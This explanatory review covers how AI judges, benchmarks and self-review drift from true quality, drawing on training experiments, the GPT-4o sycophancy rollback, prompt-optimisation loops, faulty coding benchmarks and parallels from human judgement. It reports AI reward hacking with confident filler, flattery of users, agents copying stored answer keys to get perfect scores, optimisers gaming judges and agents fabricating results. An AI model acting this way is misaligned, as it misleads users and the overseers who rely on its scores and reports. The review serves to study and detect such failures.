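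Committing first helps only if the judge can do the task. On a set of 120 programming problems, committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, which wrote mostly incorrect programs itself, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

Zhou then trained the model using as its reward the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same. Two rounds are too few to show whether a judge and a model that kept training together would come to share mistakes, as the voting copies do in majority-vote training.

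### Limits of the audit

The evidence comes from a single-author preprint, and the models are small, with at most 14 billion weights. The largest gaps appeared when the model couldn't reason at length. The model was right 89 per cent of the time on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

Training a model against a judge doesn't always inflate the judge's grades. When Gemma was both the model and the judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24 per cent in all five.

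Selection can also widen the gap without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of the 120 problems, then checked them with tests hidden from the judge. Keeping the program the judge rated highest, instead of a random one, widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, but the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. If the judge's errors had been random, choosing from more programs would have given better ones.

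For some judges, the wording of the instructions mattered even more than the choice of judge. With strict instructions, the share of its own favourite programs that Llama accepted was 0.11 below the share that were correct. With lenient instructions, it was 0.72 above for the same programs.

Like majority voting, committing first also requires final answers that can be compared with each other. Zhou leaves extending the method to essays and other open-ended work for future research.

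### A few true answers in the reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on GSM8K by asking a judge "Is the answer correct?" about each solution. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would reply "Yes". In the main version, the model was its own judge, so the judge changed throughout training. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, almost as fast as in a comparison run that used the correct answers.

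When the researchers then trained for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model's solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times. Adding three fixed judges from other developers and averaging the results made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

Showing the judge the true answer for 10 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse. The judge graded the rest without help, as before. When it saw the answers for only 1 per cent, accuracy fell slightly at most.

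Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a few known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help, because it falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. Suppose that writing confident filler instead of solving the problem raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99. The reward rises by about 0.04 per problem, or about 4 over 99 problems. On the hundredth problem, the judge sees the true answer, and the probability of "Yes" is 0.95 for a right solution but 0.001 for a wrong one. Filler then reduces the reward by almost 7 on that problem, which is more than the total gain on the other 99.

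If the model learns on the checked problems that filler isn't rewarded, it may also write less of it on the others, because it can't tell which problems are checked. In the ruler workshop, by contrast, a check that removed 1 per cent of the error from each copy left a large bias. The GSM8K result comes from one kind of task with short, exact answers, so it doesn't establish that checking 1 per cent would be enough for other tasks.

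Grading a model against true answers can also reward the wrong habit. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer with every training problem, then replaced it with a random one in the final test. A model trained against the answer key had learned to justify whatever answer it was given, as had a model whose judge was asked only whether the answer was correct. For a third model, the researchers asked the judge whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even if that answer didn't match the correct one. This model got over 80 per cent right in the final test. The judge did better than the answer key here because the researchers knew which habit they wanted to prevent and wrote a question about it.

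### Judges without reference answers

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports success with a method, later named RLSR, in which the judge has no reference answers. One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

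The model and its judge both started as Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge stayed fixed. It read only the proposed solution, so the model couldn't influence it with extra commentary. The researchers tried four sets of instructions for the judge. With three of them, the model found wrong solutions that the judge would accept, and its real performance suffered. With the fourth and most explicit set, the model improved by about 20 per cent over its starting point, about as much as it did when a program checked the arithmetic.

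The checking program never supplied the reward in the successful run, but it still influenced the result. Simonds and colleagues repeatedly revised the instructions to reduce false positives, and the program's results showed which version remained reliable during training. Without the program, they would have had four sets of instructions and four rising rewards, with no easy way to tell which run had succeeded.

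The same paper describes a fuller loop for integration problems in calculus, whose solutions can be checked by differentiating them. Qwen 2.5 7B generated practice problems, solved them and trained on the verdicts of a fixed copy of itself. Its score on a 2025 qualifying exam for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Integration Bee rose by eight points to 43 per cent, then levelled off. The researchers compare this with 42 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the exam has only 20 questions, so a one-point difference means little. People checked the final answers by hand. The practice problems were variants of questions from the exam, so human examiners had indirectly chosen what the model practised.

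On a simpler set of integrals, the model improved even though the judge accepted about 10 per cent of bad solutions and rejected about 10 per cent of good ones. In another test, GPT-4o judged a stronger model, which rose from 50 to 67 per cent on the exam, although GPT-4o scored only 42 per cent. GPT-4o was harder to exploit than the smaller judge. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether models will get better at exploiting judges faster than judges get better at detecting exploitation.

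### Knowing when to stop a judge that trains itself

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, trained a judge to grade other models' answers against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as whether every sentence began with the word "highway". The judge explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on each criterion. A copy of the same model then scored this reasoning, and that score was the judge's reward. The researchers updated the copy after every training step, so the standard for grading the judge could change as the judge did.

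In an early version, the copy also answered yes or no. Training made "yes" more likely in both roles, which increased the reward without improving the judge. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73 per cent. In a later version, the copy instead gave a single score from 0 to 4. The reward rose less, from 0.48 to 0.66, but accuracy also rose, from 72 to 79 per cent.

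This improvement didn't last. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B as percentages of correct verdicts, except in the last row, which gives the correlation with people's ratings of summaries.

| Test | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, checked by people | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| All criteria for the same questions | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
| Medical answers, graded by physicians | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
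| Professional tasks with experts' criteria | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |
| Ratings of summaries | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

After step 130, the judge kept improving on the hard criteria while it got worse on everything else. The hard criteria came from the same collection as the training material and had the same style. Results on them were therefore a misleading measure of how well the judge would do on other work, even though people had checked the labels.

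To decide when to stop, Liu and colleagues used 100 questions with human-checked labels, which they kept out of the reward. They combined the judge's accuracy A with the average error e of the copy's scores, measured as a fraction of the 0-to-4 scale:

V = (A + 2 × (1 − e)) / 3.

The error counts double because training depends on the difference between two scores, and either may be wrong. V peaked at 0.742 at step 130, when A was 0.737. This implies that e was about 0.26, so the copy's scores were still off by an average of about one point out of four. After that, the scores got worse, as the copy began giving 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning and sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score.

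If the researchers had used accuracy alone, they would have chosen step 180. On the four tests from outside the training collection, that version was on average 5.4 points below the best score any version achieved, compared with 1.2 points at step 130. For Gemma, however, both rules led to the same step. Only Qwen3.5-9B declined sharply by the end of training, so the evidence for the more complex rule comes mainly from one model.

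The researchers used the 100 labelled questions to choose which version to keep, but not to train the judge directly. The rubrics also came from outside the loop, in a collection that other researchers had built by an automated method. Success was easier to establish than in many self-training studies, because several of the final tests used judgements by physicians, other experts or human raters.

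### Measures that evolve

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of self-improvement research, counts 14 studies in which the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of them report no fixed outside reference for those changes. Only seven of all the studies in the review report both the scores used in development and separate audit scores for the same rounds. Without both, readers can't tell whether the two sets of scores diverge.

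The review mentions one system that does use an outside reference. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets AI agents and their evaluators evolve together, but tests each replacement evaluator against fixed labels.

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle with very few labels. One loop develops an agent's skills, and a linked loop develops the measure used to decide which skills to keep. The measure combines small detectors, each for a particular fault. A search tries different combinations and favours those that agree with a reference set of only ten items. The search also uses consensus over unlabelled outputs.

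With only ten items, a bad measure can easily pass by luck. If each item had two possible labels, a measure that assigned labels at random would match all ten about once in 1,024 attempts. A search through 10,000 such measures would find about ten that seemed perfect. Zhang and colleagues therefore audit the measure against a separate reference set that the search never uses.

The researchers tested the system on writing programs, querying company databases and writing reports. The skill loop achieved 88 to 110 per cent as much improvement with the evolved measure as with true answers or, where there were none, the best available rubric. When they removed the safeguards that tied the measure to the reference items, it became a detector that no longer measured anything useful.

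The system still gamed the rubric for reports. An independent judge caught this, and the researchers fixed it by adding one detector. A judge that took the task into account then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. This is weaker evidence than a test that runs a program, because judges can share a preference for writing that merely looks good.

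## What deployed AI systems and AI-run research have shown

Zhou and the other researchers who trained models against a judge could keep an answer key out of the training loop and watch the judge's scores diverge from it. Companies seldom have such a key for a deployed product, because nobody has written down the right reply to every message a customer might send. Most of what outsiders know about drift in deployed systems comes from the developers' own accounts, written after something went wrong.

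These accounts omit failures that nobody noticed and probably overrepresent sudden ones. Suppose 50 systems fail suddenly and 50 fail slowly, and their developers notice 90% of the sudden failures but only 10% of the slow ones. Even if the developers publish every failure they notice, 45 of the 50 published cases will be sudden. Readers can learn from such cases how a measure failed and what exposed the failure, but not how often such failures happen.

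### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post OpenAI published that week, attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI then published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

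OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but ratings can also favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

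An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count w times as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w. The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.5. At w = 0.6, the flattering answer scores 1.14 and the honest one 1.10, so training begins to favour flattery although the main reward hasn't changed. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the real weights.

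OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, showed no problems, but none of those used to approve launches measured flattery. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward, so a model trained to please raters was likely to pass.

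Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before its release, thought this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody explicitly flagged. The company chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Many users shared screenshots of the flattery, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

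OpenAI judged the model partly by whether people liked an answer when they read it, but wanted an assistant that served them well over time. Even if users are the best judges of what they want, the model had drifted from OpenAI's own target, because the Model Spec already discouraged flattery before the launch. The ratings also depended on what people had seen when they gave them. Someone who reads that their business idea is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, but may reconsider after seeing ChatGPT tell a stranger the same about a much worse idea.

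All the inside detail comes from OpenAI, and its posts don't include the data an outsider would need to work out how much each change contributed. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the first post "relatively thin" and welcomed the second.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block future launches if testers' impressions are bad, even when the numbers look good. Previously, its expert testers could evaluate a model but could not block its launch.

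### Programs that rewrite their own instructions

Developers can improve an AI system without retraining it by rewriting its prompt, the instructions it receives with each task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running loops that do this automatically, mostly for reviewing contracts and checking legal compliance. One language model proposes a change to the prompt, the system works through a set of test cases with the new prompt, and a program keeps the change if the score doesn't drop. For many of the test cases, a judge model decides whether the system passed.

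Wahi sorts the failures into four classes by where the score went wrong. (Wahi refers to eleven failures, but the paper's list has twelve entries.) The table gives one example of each class.

| Where the score went wrong | Example | What contradicted the score |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | It gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the program would exhaust its memory and crash under sustained load | A human expert's rating of 1 |
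| The scoring software | A prompt without any marking criteria scored better than the original | A person who inspected the winning prompt |
| The answer key | It listed a contract without required tax clauses as compliant, so the loop deleted correct tax rules from the prompt | Written comments by the human reviewers behind the key |
| The system under test | Agents found stored copies of the answers and scored 47 out of 47 | A test case that no honest agent could pass |

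An automated loop revised an AI judge's prompt to bring its ratings of computer code closer to those of human experts. The optimiser replaced the marking criteria in the prompt with a placeholder, and the judge, with no criteria to apply, wrote ordinary prose. The scoring software couldn't find any ratings in the prose and entered a 3 for everything without flagging the problem. The experts' ratings were mostly closer to 3 than the judge's earlier ones had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale, and the loop adopted the prompt without criteria.

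A mistake in the answer key exposed the agents that copied from it. The key marked a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation of the rules. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, so an agent that gave it must have seen the key. When Wahi removed the stored files and the agents' access to them, the score fell from 100 to 68 per cent. The same thing had happened on five other sets of cases, where scores without copying ranged from 35 to 89 per cent.

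Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The method catches any leak of the whole answer key, including kinds nobody has thought of. It would miss an agent that copied most of the answers and deliberately failed the planted ones.

In another loop, the optimiser found that a judge was more likely to pass explanations containing certain technical terms. It rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with them, and the share that passed rose from 23 to 80 per cent, although the system was no better at finding faults in contracts.

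Wahi also tried to improve a judge by adjusting its instructions to make its ratings of 15 code directories match those of senior engineers. The ratings came to match exactly on 12 of the 15 (80 per cent). With the same instructions, they matched on 28 of the full set of 54 directories (51.9 per cent). If the judge again matched on 12 of the original 15, it matched on only 16 of the other 39 (41 per cent).

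That drop is hard to interpret because people had rated only the first 15 directories. Another model, which Wahi had tuned to imitate those human ratings, labeled the other 39. The judge may have done badly on unfamiliar code, or the two models' labels may have differed, with no human rating to show which was right. Wahi admits that this puts a language model in the position the paper warns against.

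Four rewordings of the marking criteria left agreement at 23 to 25 of the 54 directories, no better than the original 25. Agreement rose to 28 when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Wahi regards this as the only real gain, which is plausible because a judge that gives its score first can then produce reasons to fit it. But a gain of three directories in a single run is weak evidence.

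To fix this, Wahi lets simple mechanical rules overrule the judges. For example, a program rejects any change that tells the system to open files or that alters the required format of its output. A judge then reviews the wording of the remaining changes, and the loop reverses a change if the pass rate falls afterwards. In about fifty rounds, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of these, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 89 to 33 per cent. The 13 also include the prompt without marking criteria, which the paper elsewhere says only a human audit caught, so the count may overstate how well the automatic safeguards worked.

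The best evidence that the loop produced a real improvement comes from the largest set, where the optimiser could see 81 cases and 19 were hidden. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the visible cases and by 10.5 on the hidden ones. Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. However, a 10.5-point gain on 19 cases is only two more passes, and rerunning an unchanged test could change the result by one.

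Running the test cases in that run also used about 45 million tokens, while the models that proposed and reviewed changes used about 15,000. A developer who wants to save money will therefore be tempted to cut back on testing, even though testing could expose a false gain.

All of this is one engineer's account of internal systems that other researchers can't inspect, and every model involved came from the same family. In a later paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that a prompt has an advantage over a model's weights because anyone can read it, compare it with last month's version and notice that the tax rules have gone. But a small change in wording can have large effects that a reader wouldn't predict, and a bad instruction in a shared prompt affects every answer that follows.

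### Benchmarks with faulty answer keys

Developers use scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems, to compare their models and decide which methods to pursue. A wrong answer key can therefore misdirect work at several companies at once.

SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of how well models can program.

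By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were at fault, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the engineers found serious faults in 82 of the problems, or 59.4 per cent. In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

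OpenAI audited 138 difficult problems and found 82 of them, or 59.4 per cent, faulty. Those 82 make up 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, which the best models had nearly reached.

A model could still pass some faulty tests if it had memorized the official fix, since the projects' code is public and developers train models on it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the project's release notes, which described a setting that the tests required but the problem didn't mention. OpenAI then tested models from three companies, including its own, and each could reproduce some of the problems or official fixes. Because the faulty tests limited how high a model could score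 without memorization, gains near that limit were increasingly a sign that the model had been exposed to the answers.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this set too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming that 200 were broken. In a separate review, software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

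A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would therefore score about 70 per cent. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete repair passes, which makes models look better than they are. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the AI agents did so in 4.1 per cent. The two reviews differed more on this fault than on any other.

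Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an even larger share of errors in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take a research mathematician several hours each. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the figure was 42 per cent. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 out of the original 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

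| Benchmark | Problems | Examined closely | Found faulty | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 286 | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | all, with AI assistance | 147 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version and that their ranking hardly changed. The old version had therefore understated what the models could do. Such errors needn't mislead a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better at mathematics, but they matter more to someone judging how close models are to solving the hardest problems.

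In all three cases, the organisation that found the errors had created or recommended the benchmark, and each published a correction that embarrassed it. But these organisations also had a stake in the results. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks measure. It also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

The way auditors choose problems affects which errors they find. If they start from problems that a model failed, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, they will find right answers that the tests rejected, but hardly any wrong answers that the tests accepted. AI models that help with the search can now find mistakes that experts missed, but a model will miss any mistake it shares with the answer key. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers reviewed only the tasks that the automatic filter had flagged, so they couldn't catch errors in the tasks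 it passed over.

### AI agents that review their own research

Some developers now use AI agents, models that can run programs and work for days on a task, to do AI research. Many published tests of such agents use problems with a numerical score, such as how fast a small model trains. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that has no such score. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question.

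The researchers did this with two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar inputs. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and additional credit for experiments, and they did all the programming without human help. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

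The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a second agent and an outside reviewing service. In dozens of rounds, their self-review never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents added caveats to their findings in response but kept going in the same direction. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that, although both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model credit unspent.

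The agents had their measurements checked but never redid the work based on them. They could answer a reviewer's complaint easily by adding a caveat, and nothing in the set-up forced them to start again.

The agents' own experiments were a worse measure of their ideas than the reviews. Early on, the agents proposed ideas that closely resembled those in the papers, but they discarded them after poor results on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up.

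Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the researchers acknowledge in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that they are known for a particular position in the debate on whether AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They recruited collaborators with other views, and the team still disagrees about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into early beliefs and couldn't use criticism. When the team repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, nearly all the same failures appeared. The team plans further tests with newer models.

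Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences where reviewers don't know who wrote them. Hiding the authorship avoids one bias, but peer review is still noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been rerun. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many. If reviewers accept one bad paper in ten, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of at least one acceptance, and can announce it without mentioning the rejections.

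AI reviewers could provide many more readings. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes one built on OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes five reviews of each paper and then combines them, acting as a conference chair. Its judgements seemed to be in line with average expert opinion, though the paper notes that the comparison isn't exact because it involved submissions from two conferences.

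Agreement about conference submissions may not carry over to papers written by agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* tested agents that reviewed their own work at each stage, and found that some had fabricated results. It lists fabrication as one reason an AI reviewer misjudged the papers. An invented table of results can look just like a real one, so a reviewer needs the code and experiment records to tell them apart.

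In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions as well, and the project released five of the resulting papers. AI reviewers rated them acceptable or borderline for a workshop, below the standard of a main conference, and weak on novelty. But nobody had compared these reviewers' verdicts with human decisions, as the paper states. Zhou's judge accepted most of a model's wrong answers, so a favourable verdict from an uncalibrated reviewer could be very weak evidence of quality. The researchers could have calibrated the AI reviewers by having them grade papers that human committees had already accepted or rejected.

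Agents have done much better on research with a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. One example that Kirgis and colleagues list is the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, which Wen and colleagues described in 2026. Several agents worked in parallel on a problem from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score was how well the strong model performed after training. The agents reportedly did better than human researchers in a limited comparison.

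In AI as Normal Technology, Kirgis's co-authors argue that success on such tasks will speed up narrow work, such as making models more efficient, but won't lead to explosive progress. They accept that the question is still open. The answer depends largely on how many important research problems can be scored reliably. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, decides which new versions to keep by their results on SWE-bench problems and another programming test. If the language model inside it has seen some of the official fixes, a version that is better at recalling them could outscore one that is better at programming.

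## Experiments on people who judge their own results

An employer sees how the people she hires turn out, but she rarely learns what became of the applicants she turned away. Hiring people may also help them succeed. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued that feedback like this lets people stay confident in judgement that is no better than guesswork.

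### A useless selector with a good record

Suppose a foundation has 200 applicants for 100 research fellowships, and half of the applicants would have successful careers without any help. Its committee chooses no better than a lottery, so about 50 of its 100 fellows would have succeeded anyway. But a fellowship's money and contacts raise any recipient's chance of success by 30 percentage points, so about 80 fellows succeed. The committee sees the 80 per cent success rate and concludes that it is good at choosing fellows.

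A skilled committee could have a worse record. If 70 per cent of the people it chose would have succeeded without its fellowship, and the fellowship helped no one, its success rate would be only 70 per cent.

Following up the rejected applicants wouldn't expose the first committee's mistake. Only 50 of those 100 succeed, compared with 80 per cent of the fellows. The gap looks like excellent judgement, but the fellowship accounts for all of it. To test its judgement, the committee would have to give fellowships to some applicants it meant to reject, who would also succeed 80 per cent of the time.

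In 1979, a medical school in Houston in effect tested its own interview rankings by accident. After it had chosen its 150 students, the Texas legislature told it to admit 50 more, and the applicants still available were ones it had ranked near the bottom after interviews. DeVaul and colleagues (1987), in *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students*, found no meaningful difference between the two groups' performance, either at medical school or in their first year of training afterwards. Everyone in both groups had done well enough on paper to get an interview, so the result counts against the interview rankings but not against selection as a whole.

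Einhorn gave another example in 1980. A waiter in a crowded restaurant can't look after every table properly, so he guesses which diners will tip well and gives them better service. If good service brings good tips, his guesses will come true even if he made them at random. He could test his guesses by neglecting some of the diners he expects to tip well, but he would lose money if he was right about them.

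### Who was typing?

In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who can't speak, often a person with autism, while that person types. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, an education professor at Syracuse University, brought it to the United States around 1990. People whom professionals had considered severely intellectually disabled began to produce fluent sentences. Facilitators believed that they were only steadying the hand. The messages made sense and fitted what the facilitators knew of the person's life. This seemed to confirm their belief, but it would also have been true if the facilitators were writing the messages themselves.

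Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz (1993) found a way to separate the two possibilities. In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, they tested 12 clients and nine facilitators at the O.D. Heck centre in New York State. They showed the clients pictures and asked them to type what they saw. In some trials the facilitator saw no picture, and in others the client typed without help. In the rest, the client and facilitator each saw a picture, not always the same one, and neither knew what the other saw.

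The clients couldn't name the pictures without a facilitator's help. When the client and facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct names typed were for the facilitator's picture. The facilitators had been writing the messages without knowing it.

Many practitioners rejected such tests, arguing that testing made clients anxious and destroyed their trust in the facilitator, or that people with autism have particular trouble naming things on demand. These objections might explain why a client typed nothing or typed wrong words, but not why a client looking at one object would type the name of another that only the facilitator could see.

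The question was urgent because staff acted on what the clients seemed to write. According to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on a website critical of the method, the researchers at O.D. Heck understood that messages could change where clients lived or what medication they took. In Maine in 1992, messages typed with the facilitator Janyce Boynton accused a girl's family of sexual abuse. Howard Shane, a specialist in communication disorders, tested the pair for the court. When he showed the girl a key and Boynton a cup, they typed "cup". Boynton gave up the method and later became one of its best-known critics.

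Others continued to use facilitated communication. A few researchers reported positive results, including Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996), who found that after weeks of practice some clients could pass on words their facilitator hadn't seen. Reviewers criticised the controls in these studies. In *Facilitated Communication and Authorship* (2014), Schlosser and colleagues reviewed the controlled research and concluded that the facilitators were writing the messages. Supporters point to clients who eventually typed without anyone touching them, but critics reply that a helper who holds the keyboard or sits close by can still give cues.

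People can write whole sentences without noticing that they are doing so, and *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) produced a milder version of this effect in ordinary students. The researchers asked each student to sense a partner's answers to yes-or-no questions from slight movements of the partner's fingers, and to press the key for the partner. The partner was working for the researchers and never heard the questions. The students still answered easy questions correctly far more often than chance would predict, and they attributed the answers partly to their partner.

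### Managers who take the measure for the goal

Suppose a hotel chain wants its guests to feel welcome and measures this by how quickly they check in. A manager who earns a bonus for speed may rush guests despite knowing that they dislike it, which is called gaming. In surrogation, the manager comes to believe that welcoming guests well means checking them in quickly.

In *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments that compared ways of paying managers. Managers were more likely to surrogate when their pay was tied to a measure, but less so when it depended on several measures of the same goal. In the hotel, a manager who also sees complaints and return visits is less likely to mistake check-in time for the whole of a guest's experience. Managers paid on several measures still have a financial incentive, so the improvement suggests that they weren't acting only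 for the money.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that people were also less prone to surrogation if they had helped choose the strategy. One plausible reason is that someone who chose between a warmer welcome and lower prices remembers why check-in times were measured.

*Surrogation*, a seminar paper on the role of measurement and mental effort, reports that people began to surrogate, or treat a measure as if it were the real goal, when the measure was merely present, even when no pay depended on it. It also reports support for the idea that surrogation takes less mental effort than keeping the real goal in mind. If so, a company that abolishes bonuses but still sends its managers a weekly chart of check-in times has removed only part of the problem.

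All these results come from experiments in which the researchers set the real goal, so they can tell when someone has lost sight of it. In a company, the goal may be vague or disputed, so it is harder to tell how common surrogation is or how much damage it does.

### Developers and the clock

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, ran a trial with software developers who recorded how long their work took but still misjudged what had made it faster or slower. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. When allowed AI,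 they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The table translates the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
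| Estimate from the recorded times | 119 |

The developers believed that AI had reduced the time their work took by a fifth, when it had apparently increased it by almost as much. The slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Even at 2 per cent, the developers' estimate would have been 22 percentage points too favourable.

The developers in this trial recorded their own working times, including the ones that contradicted their belief. METR also collected screen recordings, and its researchers labelled 143 hours of them in detail, about 29 per cent of the total. When developers were allowed to use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They were also idle somewhat more.

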